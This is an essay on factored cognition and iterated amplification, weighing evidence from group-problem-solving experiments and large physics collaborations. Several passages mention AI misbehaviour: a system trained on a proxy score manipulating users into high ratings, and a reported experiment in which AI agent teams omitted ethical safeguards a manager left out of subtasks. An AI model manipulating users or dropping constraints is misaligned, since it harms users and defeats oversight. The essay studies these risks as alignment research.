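# Human division of labor in science and organizations as evidence about factored cognition

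## Factored cognition and the argument from human organizations

Factored cognition is a proposed way of solving hard problems by splitting each one into many small subproblems, giving each subproblem to a worker (a person or an AI model) who sees little else, and combining the answers. It was the main project of Ought, a non-profit research group, in 2018. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes the workers as agents "who don't know the big picture". Nobody has settled how many problems can be solved this way. Supporters and critics both look for evidence in firms, laboratories and government offices, which have long divided intellectual work among people.

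### A small example

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of comparing two designs for a public transit system. One worker receives the question "Which design is better?" and asks three narrower ones: which is more useful, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each. The worker with the cost question splits it into construction, maintenance and non-financial costs such as disruption. The worker on construction then asks two questions small enough to answer directly. One person finds comparable projects and estimates their costs, and another works out how this project differs from them.

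The workers then pass their answers back up. Two of the answers together give a construction estimate, which goes into the cost comparison, and the worker at the top weighs cost against usefulness and risk. The worker at the top never reads about the old projects, and whoever looked them up never needs to see a route map.

In a decomposition tree, a worker splits a question and passes the parts to others, who may split them again, and the answers come back to whoever asked. Each worker has a bounded context, meaning a fixed limit on what that worker may read, remember or spend time on. Ought usually sets the time limit at 15 minutes. In Ought's design, as described in Andreas Stuhlmüller's 2018 talk *Factored Cognition*, each worker gets a question, a scratchpad and a way to ask subquestions, and workers exchange only questions and answers. But a message can contain a pointer to a long document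 instead of the document itself, so a worker can still take a question about a whole book while opening only one page of it.

Ought asks the reader to imagine having 15 minutes and 100 assistants, each as able as the reader and each with 15 minutes too. Together the assistants provide about 25 hours of work. If each of them also has 100 assistants, the total passes 2,500 hours, more than a full working year, and a third layer brings it to roughly 250,000, though no one works for more than 15 minutes. Paul Christiano named the limiting case HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", in which a person answers questions by consulting copies of themselves, who can do the same, without end. HCH defines what a person's judgement would come to with unlimited help. Nobody could build it, but a real system might approximate it. *The Era of Agentic Organization* (2025) describes a more practical arrangement,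 in which a model acts as organizer and hands subtasks to other models. The paper proposes as future work that a worker with a broad question could become an organizer too.

Supplying enough hours of work is easier than replacing what one person learns over those hours. Stuhlmüller's example of a hard case is an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook. A student who reaches it has already worked through many easier ones and picked up concepts and habits. In a tree of 15-minute workers, none has done the earlier exercises, so the workers would have to write all of that down, and Stuhlmüller said it was not entirely clear to him how.

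### Why it matters for supervising AI

Developers train an AI model by scoring what it does. The rules of Go determine the score for a game, and a person can score a model's labels for photographs. Christiano and colleagues considered tasks they call "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. No single person can do these tasks, or take in enough to judge whether someone else has done them well. A developer who uses a convenient proxy for the score, such as user satisfaction in place of long-term benefit to society, may end up training a system to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

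Factored cognition offers a way round this. A person who could never judge a transit design as a whole might still judge whether the cost question splits sensibly into construction and maintenance, or whether two subanswers support the conclusion drawn from them. Christiano and colleagues use this idea in a training method called iterated amplification. A person answers a hard question by putting subquestions to several copies of the current model and combining their answers. Developers then train the model to give the combined answer directly, and the person repeats the process with copies of the improved model.

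Stuhlmüller's safety case is that a bad outcome would have to result from a sequence of steps that people had endorsed, which he calls "far from a guarantee" of good behavior. He is right to be cautious, because every step can look sensible while the combination is wrong. Training also discards the tree of steps, so the finished model may reach its answers by a quite different route from the one people checked.

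### The argument from organizations

All of this depends on whether real problems come apart in the required way. Christiano and colleagues tried their method on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, and the model learned them almost as quickly as it did from the correct answers. But a hand-written program did the splitting in place of a person, and they say plainly that the experiments shed no light on whether humans can decompose interesting real-world tasks. For that they turn to organizations. Getting several copies of a model to outperform one copy, they write, is analogous to getting a team to outperform its members, and human organizations often do so by a wide margin. Spelled out, the argument runs:

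1. Organizations solve problems that no member could solve or understand alone.
2. They do so by dividing the problem into parts that people can work on with a limited view of the rest.
3. The conditions that make this work are also available to a tree of bounded-context AI calls, a call being one run of a model on one prompt.

Therefore such a tree can solve problems beyond any one call.

The argument depends on premise 2 more than it seems to. An organization could succeed without working in the way premise 2 describes. Its members might talk all day until they share most of the picture, or two or three senior people might hold the whole design in their heads. Premise 1 would still be true of that organization, but its success would be poor evidence for factored cognition. *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* (2025) says that dividing labour helps only if someone can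 split the task usefully and recombine the parts. It adds that complex real-world problems often meet this condition. We need evidence from organizations to determine how often they do, and which ones.

Waites (2026) states premise 3 most bluntly, in *Artificial Organisations*. A language model can take in only so much text at once, a limit Waites calls "directly analogous to human bounded rationality", the organization theorists' term for people's limited attention, memory and powers of calculation. He reasons that since organizations exist to get round those limits in people, organizational structure should do the same for models. An AI system drafted the paper about itself under his direction, and the paper covers 474 small writing tasks. One model wrote, a second checked the draft against the sources, and a third judged the argument without seeing the sources. The checker classed 52%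 of the documents it reviewed as fabricated. That counts in favour of separate checking, but Waites ran no controlled comparison, and the analogy remains an assertion.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, have a harder result. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs one disk at a time; with twenty disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a separate small agent that saw only what it needed for that move. For every move they drew answers repeatedly until one answer led all others by *k* votes. If a single answer is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

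1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

An agent that errs once in a hundred moves would be expected to fail after about a hundred moves on its own. With a lead of three votes, the formula puts the chance of finishing the full run without an error at about one in three, and with a lead of four, at about 99%. The system finished the run without an error, and Meyerson and colleagues suggest that the approach may extend to problems "at the level of organizations and societies".

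So very long tasks can be done with very small contexts once someone has worked out the steps. But Meyerson and colleagues took the definition of a step as given, and describe finding good decompositions as a separate open question. In an organization, much of the intellectual work is deciding what the parts are.

The conclusion can also be weaker or stronger. Christiano and colleagues need only a weak version. If ten copies together do 10% better than one, training can exploit the difference, however inefficient the collaboration. Stuhlmüller asks whether a tree can match one person working over time, on essentially all important tasks, and whether a large enough tree can outperform every other systematic method. A firm that outperforms its individual employees supports the weaker claim but doesn't settle the stronger ones.

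### The opposite argument

Critics argue that these same organizations show the opposite, because they divide intellectual work badly. Handing over a half-finished problem takes a long explanation that still leaves things out. Whoever splits a task usually has to do it before understanding the task, and so divides it poorly. A difficulty in one part is often best solved in another part, where nobody knows about it. These problems would arise even if everyone worked hard, was honest and put the shared goal ahead of their ego. A tree of AI calls also splits tasks early and passes on partial explanations, so it should suffer the same losses. They may even be worse, since its workers have less time and cannot informally ask each other questions. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has pressed this criticism hardest, and the section on differences between organizations and trees of AI calls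 covers it and the replies.

Christiano and colleagues concede that dividing an interesting problem and solving the pieces independently can be much less efficient than considering it whole. But they argue that copies of a model are easier to coordinate than people, because the collaboration need not be efficient, the copies can work one after another where a human team would have to work in parallel, and nobody has to manage incentives, politics or conflicting preferences. A tree of copies would avoid most of the failures of human organizations if office politics is their main cause, but the absence of politics would help little if the cause is dividing the work.

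One recent experiment with AI agents favours the second diagnosis, at least for one kind of failure. In *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026), a manager agent split a job among sub-agents, and constraints it had not written into a subtask, including ethical ones, tended to be lost. When asked to build a recommendation system, single agents mostly added hard-coded safeguards to a language model's predictions, while teams almost always left them out. The agents had no careers to advance, so career incentives do not explain the omissions. But as the title indicates, the teams were also more effective, so the finding only partly supports the critics.

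The critics, like the supporters, must assume that evidence from organizations transfers to factored cognition. In their case, the assumption is that whatever makes organizations fail also operates in the tree. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) illustrates why this might or might not hold. In its economic model of human firms, twelve coders produce 59.5 units of output as two firms of six but only 57.2 as a single firm, because the friction of coordinating twelve people outweighs the gains from dividing the work. The paper notes that copies of one AI model share identical weights and can pass one another their complete working state, including everything in their context windows. That should reduce the friction. But factored cognition bounds each worker's context to keep each step small enough for a person to check, and a worker with a bounded context can't take in everything a colleague has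 been thinking about.

### What "nobody understands the whole" can mean

When people say that no member of an organization could understand a problem, as in Premise 1, they may mean any of three things.

The claim that no one person understands a whole project may mean that nobody knows every detail. The physicist Michael Nielsen gives the human genome as an example in his 2008 essay *Science beyond individual understanding*. No one has memorized the sequence, but some people deeply understand all the techniques that produced it and would need only rote work to learn the rest. If an organization exceeds individual understanding only in this sense, it shows that people can delegate looking things up, which few critics would dispute.

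They may mean that nobody grasps how the parts fit together. Nielsen thought the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, involved too many deep ideas for any one person to master. But he allowed that individuals could follow it in broad outline, and he expected a large group to collectively understand both the pieces and how they fit together. In a factored cognition tree, the worker at the top knows how the top-level subanswers combine, but not how the answers below them do. If successful organizations nearly always contain someone who understands how the whole fits together, they are evidence for dividing work under an architect, which a tree of bounded-context workers lacks.

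Or they may mean that nobody could check the result. Mathematicians announced the classification of the finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, in 1983, after about 100 authors had written some 500 journal articles. Others later found at least one serious gap, and repairing it took a further 1,300 pages. Nielsen worried that peer review works poorly when no one person fully understands how a result came about. But people can sometimes check a result without understanding how it was found. For example, one multiplication confirms the factors of a huge number. The claim that nobody could check the result matters most for supervising AI, but it is also the hardest to support with evidence from organizations, because when nobody can check what an organization has produced, nobody can easily tell whether it succeeded. The exception is a product that can be tested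 directly, as an aircraft can be by flying it.

The next two sections test premise 1 with evidence on how groups compare with their best members and on scientific collaborations whose authors rely on work they cannot check. Most of the remaining sections concern premise 2. The sections on near-decomposability, information hiding and established divisions of work cover when a problem can be divided cleanly and what happens when an old division no longer suits it. Those on the price system and hierarchies cover how separate workers coordinate. The sections on human computers and secret projects, crews and control rooms, and open collaboration show how little workers can know about the rest of the work and still contribute. The section on knowledge lost between levels and between people examines the critics' claim that division itself causes the damage. The comparison of organizations with trees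 of AI calls comes last and covers premise 3 and the critics' own premise about transfer.

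## Groups compared with their best members

Premise 1 is that organizations solve problems no member could solve alone. Psychologists have tested this on a small scale since the 1930s by giving the same task to individuals and to groups. The groups usually do better, but this result means little without knowing which individuals they were compared with, and how many.

Researchers say a group shows weak synergy when it outperforms its average member and strong synergy when it outperforms its best member, which is harder. They can also compare the group with a nominal group, a set of people who work alone and whose results are pooled afterwards. If a puzzle has one right answer, a nominal group succeeds whenever its best member does, so the best-member and nominal-group standards are equivalent. They differ when the task is to list as many ideas as possible, because a nominal group gets credit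 for everybody's list.

### What pooling alone would achieve

Suppose a person picked at random solves a puzzle with probability *p*. That person fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* people working separately all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 30% of people can solve the puzzle, four people working alone will include at least one solver 76% of the time (1 − 0.7^4). A group of four that succeeds 60% of the time does twice as well as an individual but worse than four people working separately. In such a group, some people who would have found the answer alone get distracted or let the others talk them out of it.

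Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, used this baseline to re-examine a much-cited experiment that M. E. Shaw published in 1932. Shaw gave three puzzles to students from a social psychology class. Of these students, 21 worked alone and the rest worked in five groups of four. One puzzle was the Towers of Hanoi with three disks, rather than the twenty used in the million-step experiment.

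| Puzzle | Individuals who solved it | Groups that solved it | Expected from pooling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three jealous husbands and their wives cross a river | 3 of 21 (14%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 46% |
| Three missionaries and three cannibals cross a river | 0 of 21 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0% |
| Towers of Hanoi | 2 of 21 (10%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 33% |

Shaw concluded that groups were far more likely to reach a correct solution, and suggested that interaction between members explained this. But on the husbands puzzle and the Towers of Hanoi, the groups barely exceeded the pooling baseline, and chance would produce gaps that large about 40% of the time. Only the missionaries puzzle shows a clear group advantage, and even there, zero out of 21 is an imprecise estimate of *p*. If one student in ten could solve that puzzle, a sample of 21 would still contain no solver about 11% of the time, and the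 baseline for a group of four would be 34%.

Lorge and Solomon also tried a model that is more relevant to factored cognition. Thirteen of Shaw's 21 individuals got the first move of the husbands puzzle wrong, while none of the groups did. They therefore supposed that a puzzle has stages, and that a group passes a stage if any member can. If a puzzle has two stages, and 30% of people can pass each one independently of the other, one person finishes it 9% of the time. If four people work alone, at least one of them finishes 31% of the time. If the four compare answers after the first stage and all continue from the right one, the group passes each stage 76% of the time and finishes 58% of the time. Some of those successes come from groups in which nobody could have solved the puzzle alone, which is a small example of premise 1.

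To apply this to the husbands puzzle, Lorge and Solomon assumed that 15% of students could do both stages, 15% just the first, 15% just the second and 55% neither. The model then predicts that 61% of groups succeed, and about 13 percentage points of that comes from groups in which no one could do both stages. They had picked the percentages to match Shaw's 60%, so the fit shows only that pooling by stages *could* explain the result. They also described a way to measure the percentages, by giving people who fail the first stage its answer and seeing who can finish.

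### A task where groups win

In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), the psychologist Patrick Laughlin and his colleagues reported a task on which groups clearly beat their best members. The experimenters secretly matched ten letters to ten numbers. On each trial, the solvers proposed an equation in letters and received the answer in letters. They then made a guess about the code and learned whether it was right. They tried to crack the code in as few trials as possible.

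Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of people working alone, and they proposed more complex equations. Scientific American reported that pairs did no better than two people working separately. Groups of four or five did no better than groups of three. *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* (Wiley and Jensen, 2006) also found that groups of three beat the best individuals from nominal groups, on a similar puzzle that substitutes letters for digits in arithmetic.

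These puzzles suit groups because a good inference is easy to recognize once someone proposes it. Suppose each letter stands for a different digit from 0 to 9, and B + F equals a two-letter number. The first letter must stand for 1, because two different digits add up to at most 17. Members who hadn't thought of this can easily see that it is right. Solving the code also takes several trials, so a group can pool its insights after each one, while people working separately pool nothing until the end. Lorge and Solomon's stages may therefore explain much of the groups' advantage.

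In *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (1991), people had to infer a general rule from examples. Given more time and evidence, groups matched the best individuals but did not outperform them. As the amount of information grew, groups more often proposed hypotheses that had emerged in discussion, but very few of these were correct.

### Brainstorming and waiting for a turn

Alex Osborn, who popularized brainstorming, claimed in 1957 that the average person thinks up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) listed 22 experiments that had compared real groups with nominal ones, in which people work alone and their ideas are pooled. The nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of the experiments. The other four, all with groups of two, found no difference.

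In their first experiment, Diehl and Stroebe gave 48 schoolboys 15 minutes to suggest ways of improving relations between Germans and foreign guest workers. Real groups of four produced about 28 different ideas on average, and nominal groups, whose members worked alone, produced about 75. The nominal groups also had more good ideas, roughly nine compared with two or three. Diehl and Stroebe suspected that members of real groups might be relying on the others to do the work, so they told some of the boys that each person's output would count separately. Those boys produced more ideas, but the gap remained. Fear of being judged reduced the output of people working alone, but in a later experiment it did not explain the gap well either.

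Having to wait for a turn explained most of the shortfall. Diehl and Stroebe put each of four students in a separate room with a set of lights showing who was speaking. When students could talk only while nobody else was talking, they produced 38 ideas per group if they could hear one another and 46 if they couldn't. When they could ignore the lights, they produced 103, almost the same as four people working alone without lights (106). Ordinary groups round a table produced 56. Each figure is an average of only three groups, but the gap between waiting and not waiting is very wide. The ordinary groups hadn't run out of time, since they talked for only 73% of the session. Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx later proposed, in *Production blocking and idea generation*, that the delay itself interferes with the thinking that produces ideas.

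So most of the loss comes from conversation, which factored cognition does not depend on. A nominal group looks more like a decomposition tree than a real group does, because its members work separately and someone else combines their answers. The brainstorming results are mild evidence for separate work, at least where combining the answers is as easy as crossing out duplicates.

### Clues split among members

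Combining answers gets much harder when each person holds different evidence. Garold Stasser and William Titus studied this problem in 1985 with a task that researchers now call a hidden profile. Suppose four people must choose between two candidates, A with eight strengths and B with four. Everyone has read about all four of B's strengths, but each person has read about a different two of A's eight. Each person therefore prefers B, and they can discover that A is better only by sharing what they have read.

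Groups often fail to pool what their members know. Hidden-profile studies, 65 of which Lu, Yuan and McLeod reviewed in a 2012 meta-analysis, show that people discuss what everyone already knows more readily than what only one of them knows. Even if members shared everything, experiments on how individuals weigh the facts suggest that almost half of groups would still choose wrongly, because members judge new information in light of the option they already prefer. *How to achieve synergy in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch, 2012) therefore argues that members need to both discuss information and think about it with enough intensity and without too much bias.

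Every member alone would pick B on this task, so a nominal group would pick B too. By the usual standards, then, a group has little room to do worse, and any group that finds A has beaten its best member. *Process gains in group decision making* therefore describes hidden profiles as tasks where groups have the potential to outperform individuals. Groups look worse when compared with one person who has read all the information.

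The group holds all the evidence it needs and still gets the answer wrong. This is the most worrying laboratory result for factored cognition, because a worker with a bounded context always holds only part of the evidence. With twelve facts, someone can fix the problem by asking each member for a full list. When there is too much evidence for one person to read, people have to decide what to pass on before they know what will matter.

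### Harder problems and larger experiments

Groups may have done poorly in past research partly because laboratory tasks are so simple. *Task complexity moderates group synergy* (Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues, 2021) tested this using a puzzle with adjustable difficulty. Participants tried to assign students to the rooms they valued most while obeying constraints such as "C and F can't live in the same room". An easy version had six students, four rooms and two constraints, and a hard one had 18 students, eight rooms and 18 constraints.

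Almaatouq and colleagues first had 1,200 people solve some of these puzzles alone. Then 828 of them came back and worked either alone or in groups of three that could communicate by text chat. For comparison, the researchers drew nominal groups of three from the people working alone and picked the best member of each by performance in the earlier round, as a manager assigning a job would have to.

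Groups scored higher than a random individual at every level of difficulty, but slightly lower than the individual with the best earlier score. They were less efficient (in score per minute) than the selected individuals on the easiest puzzles, but more efficient than even the most efficient individual on the hardest. Timestamps showed that this was because the time groups saved in reaching their best solution grew as the puzzles got harder. The time they lost afterward, in looking for further solutions and then agreeing to submit, was about the same at every level.

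I would not read too much into the word "efficient" here, because it refers to elapsed time, and three people working for one minute use three minutes of labor.

Groups also tried more solutions than the best scorers, and a wider variety, but didn't find better ones. They failed to submit their best solution about 14% of the time, compared with 6% for the best scorers. Almaatouq and colleagues suggest saving the best solution so that the group can return to it, which would fix part of the problem.

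*Better together* (Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of puzzle over video calls and found the opposite pattern. Groups of three beat individuals on easy puzzles (100% of the maximum score against 94%) and did worse on hard ones (90% against 94%), though the difference on hard puzzles fell just short of statistical significance. This is weak evidence against the 2021 result. The experiment had 85 participants instead of the planned 152, and its hard puzzles had only eight students and eight constraints. Each group condition had only seven groups, but the analysis treated their 21 members as separate results. One member of each group also had to share a screen for the group, which may have left the other two with little to do.

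A much larger experiment shows how much the answer depends on the task. Hu, Whiting and colleagues (2026), in *The Task Space*, gave 20 tasks, each at three levels of difficulty, to 1,231 people working alone, in threes or in sixes. Groups beat a random member of a nominal group in 93% of the combinations of task, difficulty and group size, and the best member in 26%. Their performance ranged from three times worse than the best individual's to 60% better. Room assignment again favoured groups more as it got harder, at least against the average member, but a reaction game called Whac-a-Mole showed the reverse, so greater difficulty does not help groups in general.

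The best predictor of a group's advantage was whether a task had an answer that people could show to be correct. Groups did well at unscrambling words and badly at moral reasoning. They beat the best individual at making words from letters but not at writing advertisements. Both tasks call for invention, but anyone can check whether a word is real, and no similar check settles whether an advertisement is good. Hu said in Knowledge at Wharton's *When do teams outperform individuals* that pooling perspectives on ambiguous problems is "very inefficient and can ultimately lead to conflict".

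The success of groups on inventive tasks does not necessarily contradict the brainstorming research, because Hu and colleagues compared groups with single members, not with everyone's ideas pooled. When the task was to think of ways to categorize food, groups listed 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual, but three or six people working separately might well have listed more between them.

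### Groups without a plan

In most of these experiments, people who barely know each other talk through a task for an hour or less. They haven't trained for roles, as members of real organizations may do for years, and usually nobody decides in advance who will do which part. The tasks are small enough for one person to attempt in a few minutes. A group's failure to match its best member is therefore weak evidence about what a planned division of work could achieve on a problem too large for any one person.

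Dividing the work may help groups. Hu and colleagues found that groups did better on tasks with separable parts, though separability mattered only about a quarter as much to their predictions as having a demonstrably correct answer. They did not vary one feature of a task while holding the rest fixed, so some other property of those tasks could explain the result.

Stafford's *The wisdom of deliberative crowds* describes a more direct test, in which groups estimated unknown quantities. The experimenters told some groups to share their initial guesses and others to divide the problem into smaller estimates and calculate the answer from those. The groups that divided the problem made smaller errors, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Individuals who received the same advice and worked alone did not get the same benefit. The gain is small, but it came from telling people how to split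 the problem, which most group experiments don't do.

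## Epistemic dependence in large scientific collaborations

Unlike the laboratory puzzles, modern particle-physics experiments are too large for anyone to attempt alone, so they are some of the strongest cases for premise 1. Their participants rely on other people's knowledge without being able to check the reasons for it, which philosophers call epistemic dependence.

The main example in Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) is a physics paper with 99 authors on how often a beam of high-energy photons produces particles containing a charm quark. One of them, William Bugg, described the work to Hardwig. Building equipment and improving the accelerator at Stanford took about 50 person-years. Around 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five regional groups analyzed the data, going through more than two million photographs and measuring 300,000 interesting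 events to find 47 that involved charm. One group spent some 60 person-years on about a third of the data. If the others worked at the same pace, the project took nearly 300 person-years.

Much of that work was the same task repeated many times, and splitting it required little more than handing out photographs. The division by expertise is better evidence for premise 1. All 99 authors were experimentalists, and none could have made the revisions to theory that their result might require. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have designed and maintained the equipment. Hardwig adds that many of the authors would not even know how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper.

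### Hardwig's argument

In Hardwig's example, person A has evidence for a claim *p*. Person B has none, but has good reason to think that A has done the work needed to find out whether *p* is true. Hardwig argues that B can then rationally believe *p*, even if B could not do that work, judge A's evidence or perhaps even understand it. Nobody can personally check more than a small part of what a complex society has found out. If it were irrational to believe the rest on trust, people would become less rational as their society learned more.

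B's reasons for believing *p* are unusual because they concern A's competence. B's learning that A has evidence for *p* does not strengthen the case for *p*, and a chain of people relying on one another must end with someone who has that evidence. Some philosophers would still call B's reasons evidence. Hardwig replies that the label matters little, because B's reasons depend on A's either way.

B still depends on experts even after checking up on A. A patient who doubts a cardiologist can ask other doctors, but then has to rely on them too. Hardwig allows that a layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who is biased or lying, but he thinks people who insist on making up their own minds about everything end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

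He then argues that scientists are in B's position within their own fields. They rarely repeat one another's experiments, and most of their footnotes are appeals to authority. He gives a schematic case with five people:

- A has established *m*, and B has established *n*.
- C relies on A for *m* and works out that *o* follows from it.
- D relies on B for *n* and on C for *o*, and works out that the two together imply *p*.
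- E relies on D for *p*.

D is in much the same position as the worker at the top of a decomposition tree. If this is the only way to reach *p*, then either D can know *p* without having the evidence for it, and perhaps without fully understanding it, or the five of them know it together and none of them knows it individually. Hardwig suggests that the second option may be easier to accept, because it preserves the idea that whoever knows something has the evidence for it. He mentions a third option in a footnote, which is to deny that cooperative science produces knowledge, but he does not find it attractive.

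Hardwig's schema leaves out the risk of error, because it describes each person as *knowing* their part, and nobody can know something false. Suppose each of the four contributions behind *p* (two findings and two inferences) has an independent 95% chance of being right. All four will be right 81% of the time. With fifty contributions, the figure falls to 8%. A long chain of trust therefore needs some way of catching mistakes, whichever of Hardwig's answers is correct.

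### Can a group know what no member knows?

Hardwig's second answer can be right only if a group can know something that its members do not. On the simplest account of group belief, a group believes whatever all or most of its members believe, which seems to rule that out.

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert rejects the simple account. Suppose Joe remarks to Karen that it is a lovely day, and Karen agrees to be pleasant. She can then tell a grumbling friend that "we" think it's a lovely day, whatever she and Joe privately think. Gilbert and Pilchman explain in *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups* that, on Gilbert's view, people believe something collectively when they are jointly committed to believing it as a body, and each may then rebuke another for denying it. The co-signers of a physics paper plausibly share such a commitment. Gilbert thinks these commitments also slow scientific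 change, because they oblige scientists not to question what the group believes, and that this is why outsiders matter. Andersen (2017) uses the history of a famous mathematical proof to dispute her explanation of the outsiders' role.

Hardwig asked who has the evidence for a result, whereas joint commitment only identifies who stands behind it. Jennifer Lackey's objection relies on this difference. *When Do Groups Know*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, presents her example of a tobacco company whose members all know that smoking causes cancer but jointly refuse to accept the evidence. If joint acceptance determined what evidence a group has, the company could become justified in believing that cigarettes are safe just by ignoring the studies.

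Lackey also shows that counting members' beliefs can leave a group with contradictory beliefs. In one example, 99 prison guards each have good reason to think that exactly one of three inmates is planning an escape. Thirty-three guards suspect Alan, 33 suspect Bart and 33 suspect Chris. All 99 believe that somebody is planning to escape, but for each inmate, 66 believe that he is not, so by majority vote the group also believes that nobody is. Lackey concludes that a group's belief is justified only if enough of the relevant members are justified in holding it and their grounds fit together. Anyone who combines answers from separate workers faces the same problem, since the answers can agree while the reasons behind them conflict.

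Alexander Bird goes furthest in detaching group knowledge from individuals. Povich defends Bird's account in *Social Knowledge and Supervenience Revisited*. On this account, a scientific community knows a truth if the truth is accessible to the relevant members and the community puts out claims, has mechanisms such as peer review for filtering out false ones, and uses the results in further research or action. Bird imagines that Dr N publishes a discovery and dies, and that everyone who read the paper then dies or forgets it. Bird holds that science still knows what Dr N found, because anyone who needs it can look it up.

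Lackey answers that the community is merely in a position to know. She argues that if no living scientist is aware of the discovery, it would be irrational for any of them to act on it, and a community can act only through its members. Povich replies with a case in which one automated system finds Dr N's paper, a second uses it to recommend a drug, and somebody approves the drug without hearing of the discovery. The community has then acted on Dr N's result. That seems a fair answer to the argument about action, though it depends on people having good reason to trust the two systems.

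Kallestrup (2022), in *Nonreductive Group Knowledge Revisited*, sides with Lackey on Dr N but thinks that an organized team can know things that none of its members know. In his example, also from Bird, a physicist shows that *p* is true and a mathematician proves that *p* implies *q*. They never talk during the work. Each sends a result to an assistant, who publishes a prewritten argument for *q* once both results have arrived. Kallestrup says that the team then knows *q*, although neither researcher yet knows that the other has succeeded.

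Whether this counts as knowledge hardly matters for premise 1, as long as the method reliably gives true answers. The example also supports premise 2, because the two researchers work separately and the final step is mechanical. But they had agreed beforehand on two results that would together settle the question, and real collaborations seldom start with such a neat division.

### How an LHC collaboration reaches a result

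ATLAS and CMS are two detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, each run by its own collaboration. Their first joint paper, *Combined Measurement of the Higgs Boson Mass in pp Collisions* (2015), has 5,154 authors. Physics Today's *First joint ATLAS and CMS paper sets record with 5154 authors* (2015) reported that only 9 of the paper's 33 pages describe the experiment and data, and the rest list contributors. Both collaborations list everyone as an author because they see no fair way to divide the credit. The author list therefore includes everyone who made the measurement possible, though far fewer people carried it out.

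Each collaboration has groups responsible for parts of the detector, such as the layers that track charged particles or those that absorb particles and record their energy. Other groups calibrate the readings and turn them into a list of particles with estimated energies and directions. An analysis team then uses that list to study a particular question. For example, a Higgs boson sometimes decays into two photons, and the team can work out its mass from their energies *E*₁ and *E*₂ and the angle *θ* between them:

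*m* = √(2*E*₁*E*₂(1 − cos *θ*)), in units where the speed of light is 1.

If the calibration overstates both energies by 1%, the mass comes out 1% too high, an error of about 1.25 GeV (the unit physicists use for particle masses). That is around five times the total uncertainty in the joint paper, so the analysts depend heavily on the people who did the calibration. But they do not have to take the calibration entirely on trust. Earlier experiments measured the mass of another particle, the Z boson, very precisely, and the Z can decay into two electrons, which leave energy in the same part of the detector as photons do. If the Z comes out at the wrong mass, a physicist can tell that something is wrong with the energies without knowing how the detector's electronics work.

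Analysts often fix their rules for selecting events before they look at the data in the region where a signal would appear. This practice, called blinding, keeps them from unconsciously adjusting the rules until a random bump looks like a discovery. Members from outside the analysis team review the work, and the rest of the collaboration can comment on the draft. Physicists can also compare the result with that of the other experiment, whose members built a different detector and analyze their own data.

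Each experiment had measured the mass in two kinds of decay, and the joint paper combined the four measurements. They were consistent with one another, a kind of agreement that Lackey's guards lack. The combined mass was 125.09 GeV, with an uncertainty of 0.21 GeV from chance variation in the data and 0.11 GeV from possible faults in the method. Combining data reduces the first kind of uncertainty. Two equally good experiments with random errors of 0.30 GeV each would have a combined random error of 0.21 GeV (0.30 divided by √2). Combining data would not reduce an error that both experiments share, such as a mistake in a theoretical calculation they both rely on.

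Nobody in either collaboration knows every detail of the work, but some members may well understand how the parts fit together. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina did years of fieldwork at CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider. She reported in *Epistemic Cultures* (1999) that physicists treated results as belonging to the whole experiment, and that constant meetings, status reports and informal talk kept them aware of what other groups were doing. ATLAS also requires new authors to do technical work for the experiment, so people who analyze data usually have some experience of the machinery. The charm experiment was similar on a smaller scale. The few people who understood the data best drafted the paper, and then the team met to argue over the methods of analysis.

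No single member could check the Higgs mass from scratch, but members can check many of the steps, and a second experiment can check the result. These collaborations therefore support premise 1 better than premise 2. Their members rely on work they could not do themselves, but they know much about the rest of the project and can ask about what they don't know.

### A planted signal and a loose cable

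LIGO, a pair of American observatories, looks for gravitational waves, the faint stretching and squeezing of space that colliding stars and black holes produce. In September 2010, a small team secretly moved the detectors' mirrors to imitate such a wave. The other members of the collaboration knew that somebody might plant a signal, but not when. They found the signal, spent months analyzing it and wrote a paper announcing the discovery. In March 2011, at a collaboration meeting, the leaders opened a sealed envelope and revealed that the signal was false.

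Few organizations test their whole process, from the instruments to the finished report, against an answer that somebody already knows. LIGO passed this time, whereas in 2007 its members had noticed a planted signal but had not judged it strong enough to claim a detection. However, the test covers only one kind of mistake. The false wave moved the mirrors just as a real one would, so the exercise showed that the collaboration could recognize a genuine signal, but it showed much less about whether members would notice that an apparent signal came from faulty equipment.

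OPERA, a detector in Italy, had such a fault. It recorded neutrinos, very light particles that pass easily through rock, sent from CERN about 730 kilometers away. In September 2011 the collaboration reported that the neutrinos arrived about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, which contradicts relativity. Its members had already spent months looking for a mistake, and they asked other physicists to help find one. Early in 2012 they traced most of the discrepancy to a badly connected fiber-optic cable that carried the time signal to the experiment's clock. Another detector in the same Italian laboratory found no sign that neutrinos travel faster than light.

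More analysts would not have helped, because they would all have used times from the same clock. The problem was in a part of the chain that everyone relied on but few had reason to inspect. The outside checks worked, but physicists put so much effort into them partly because the result was so hard to believe. If the same cable had shifted a less surprising measurement by the same amount, the error might have gone unnoticed for years.

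### A proof that no one has read

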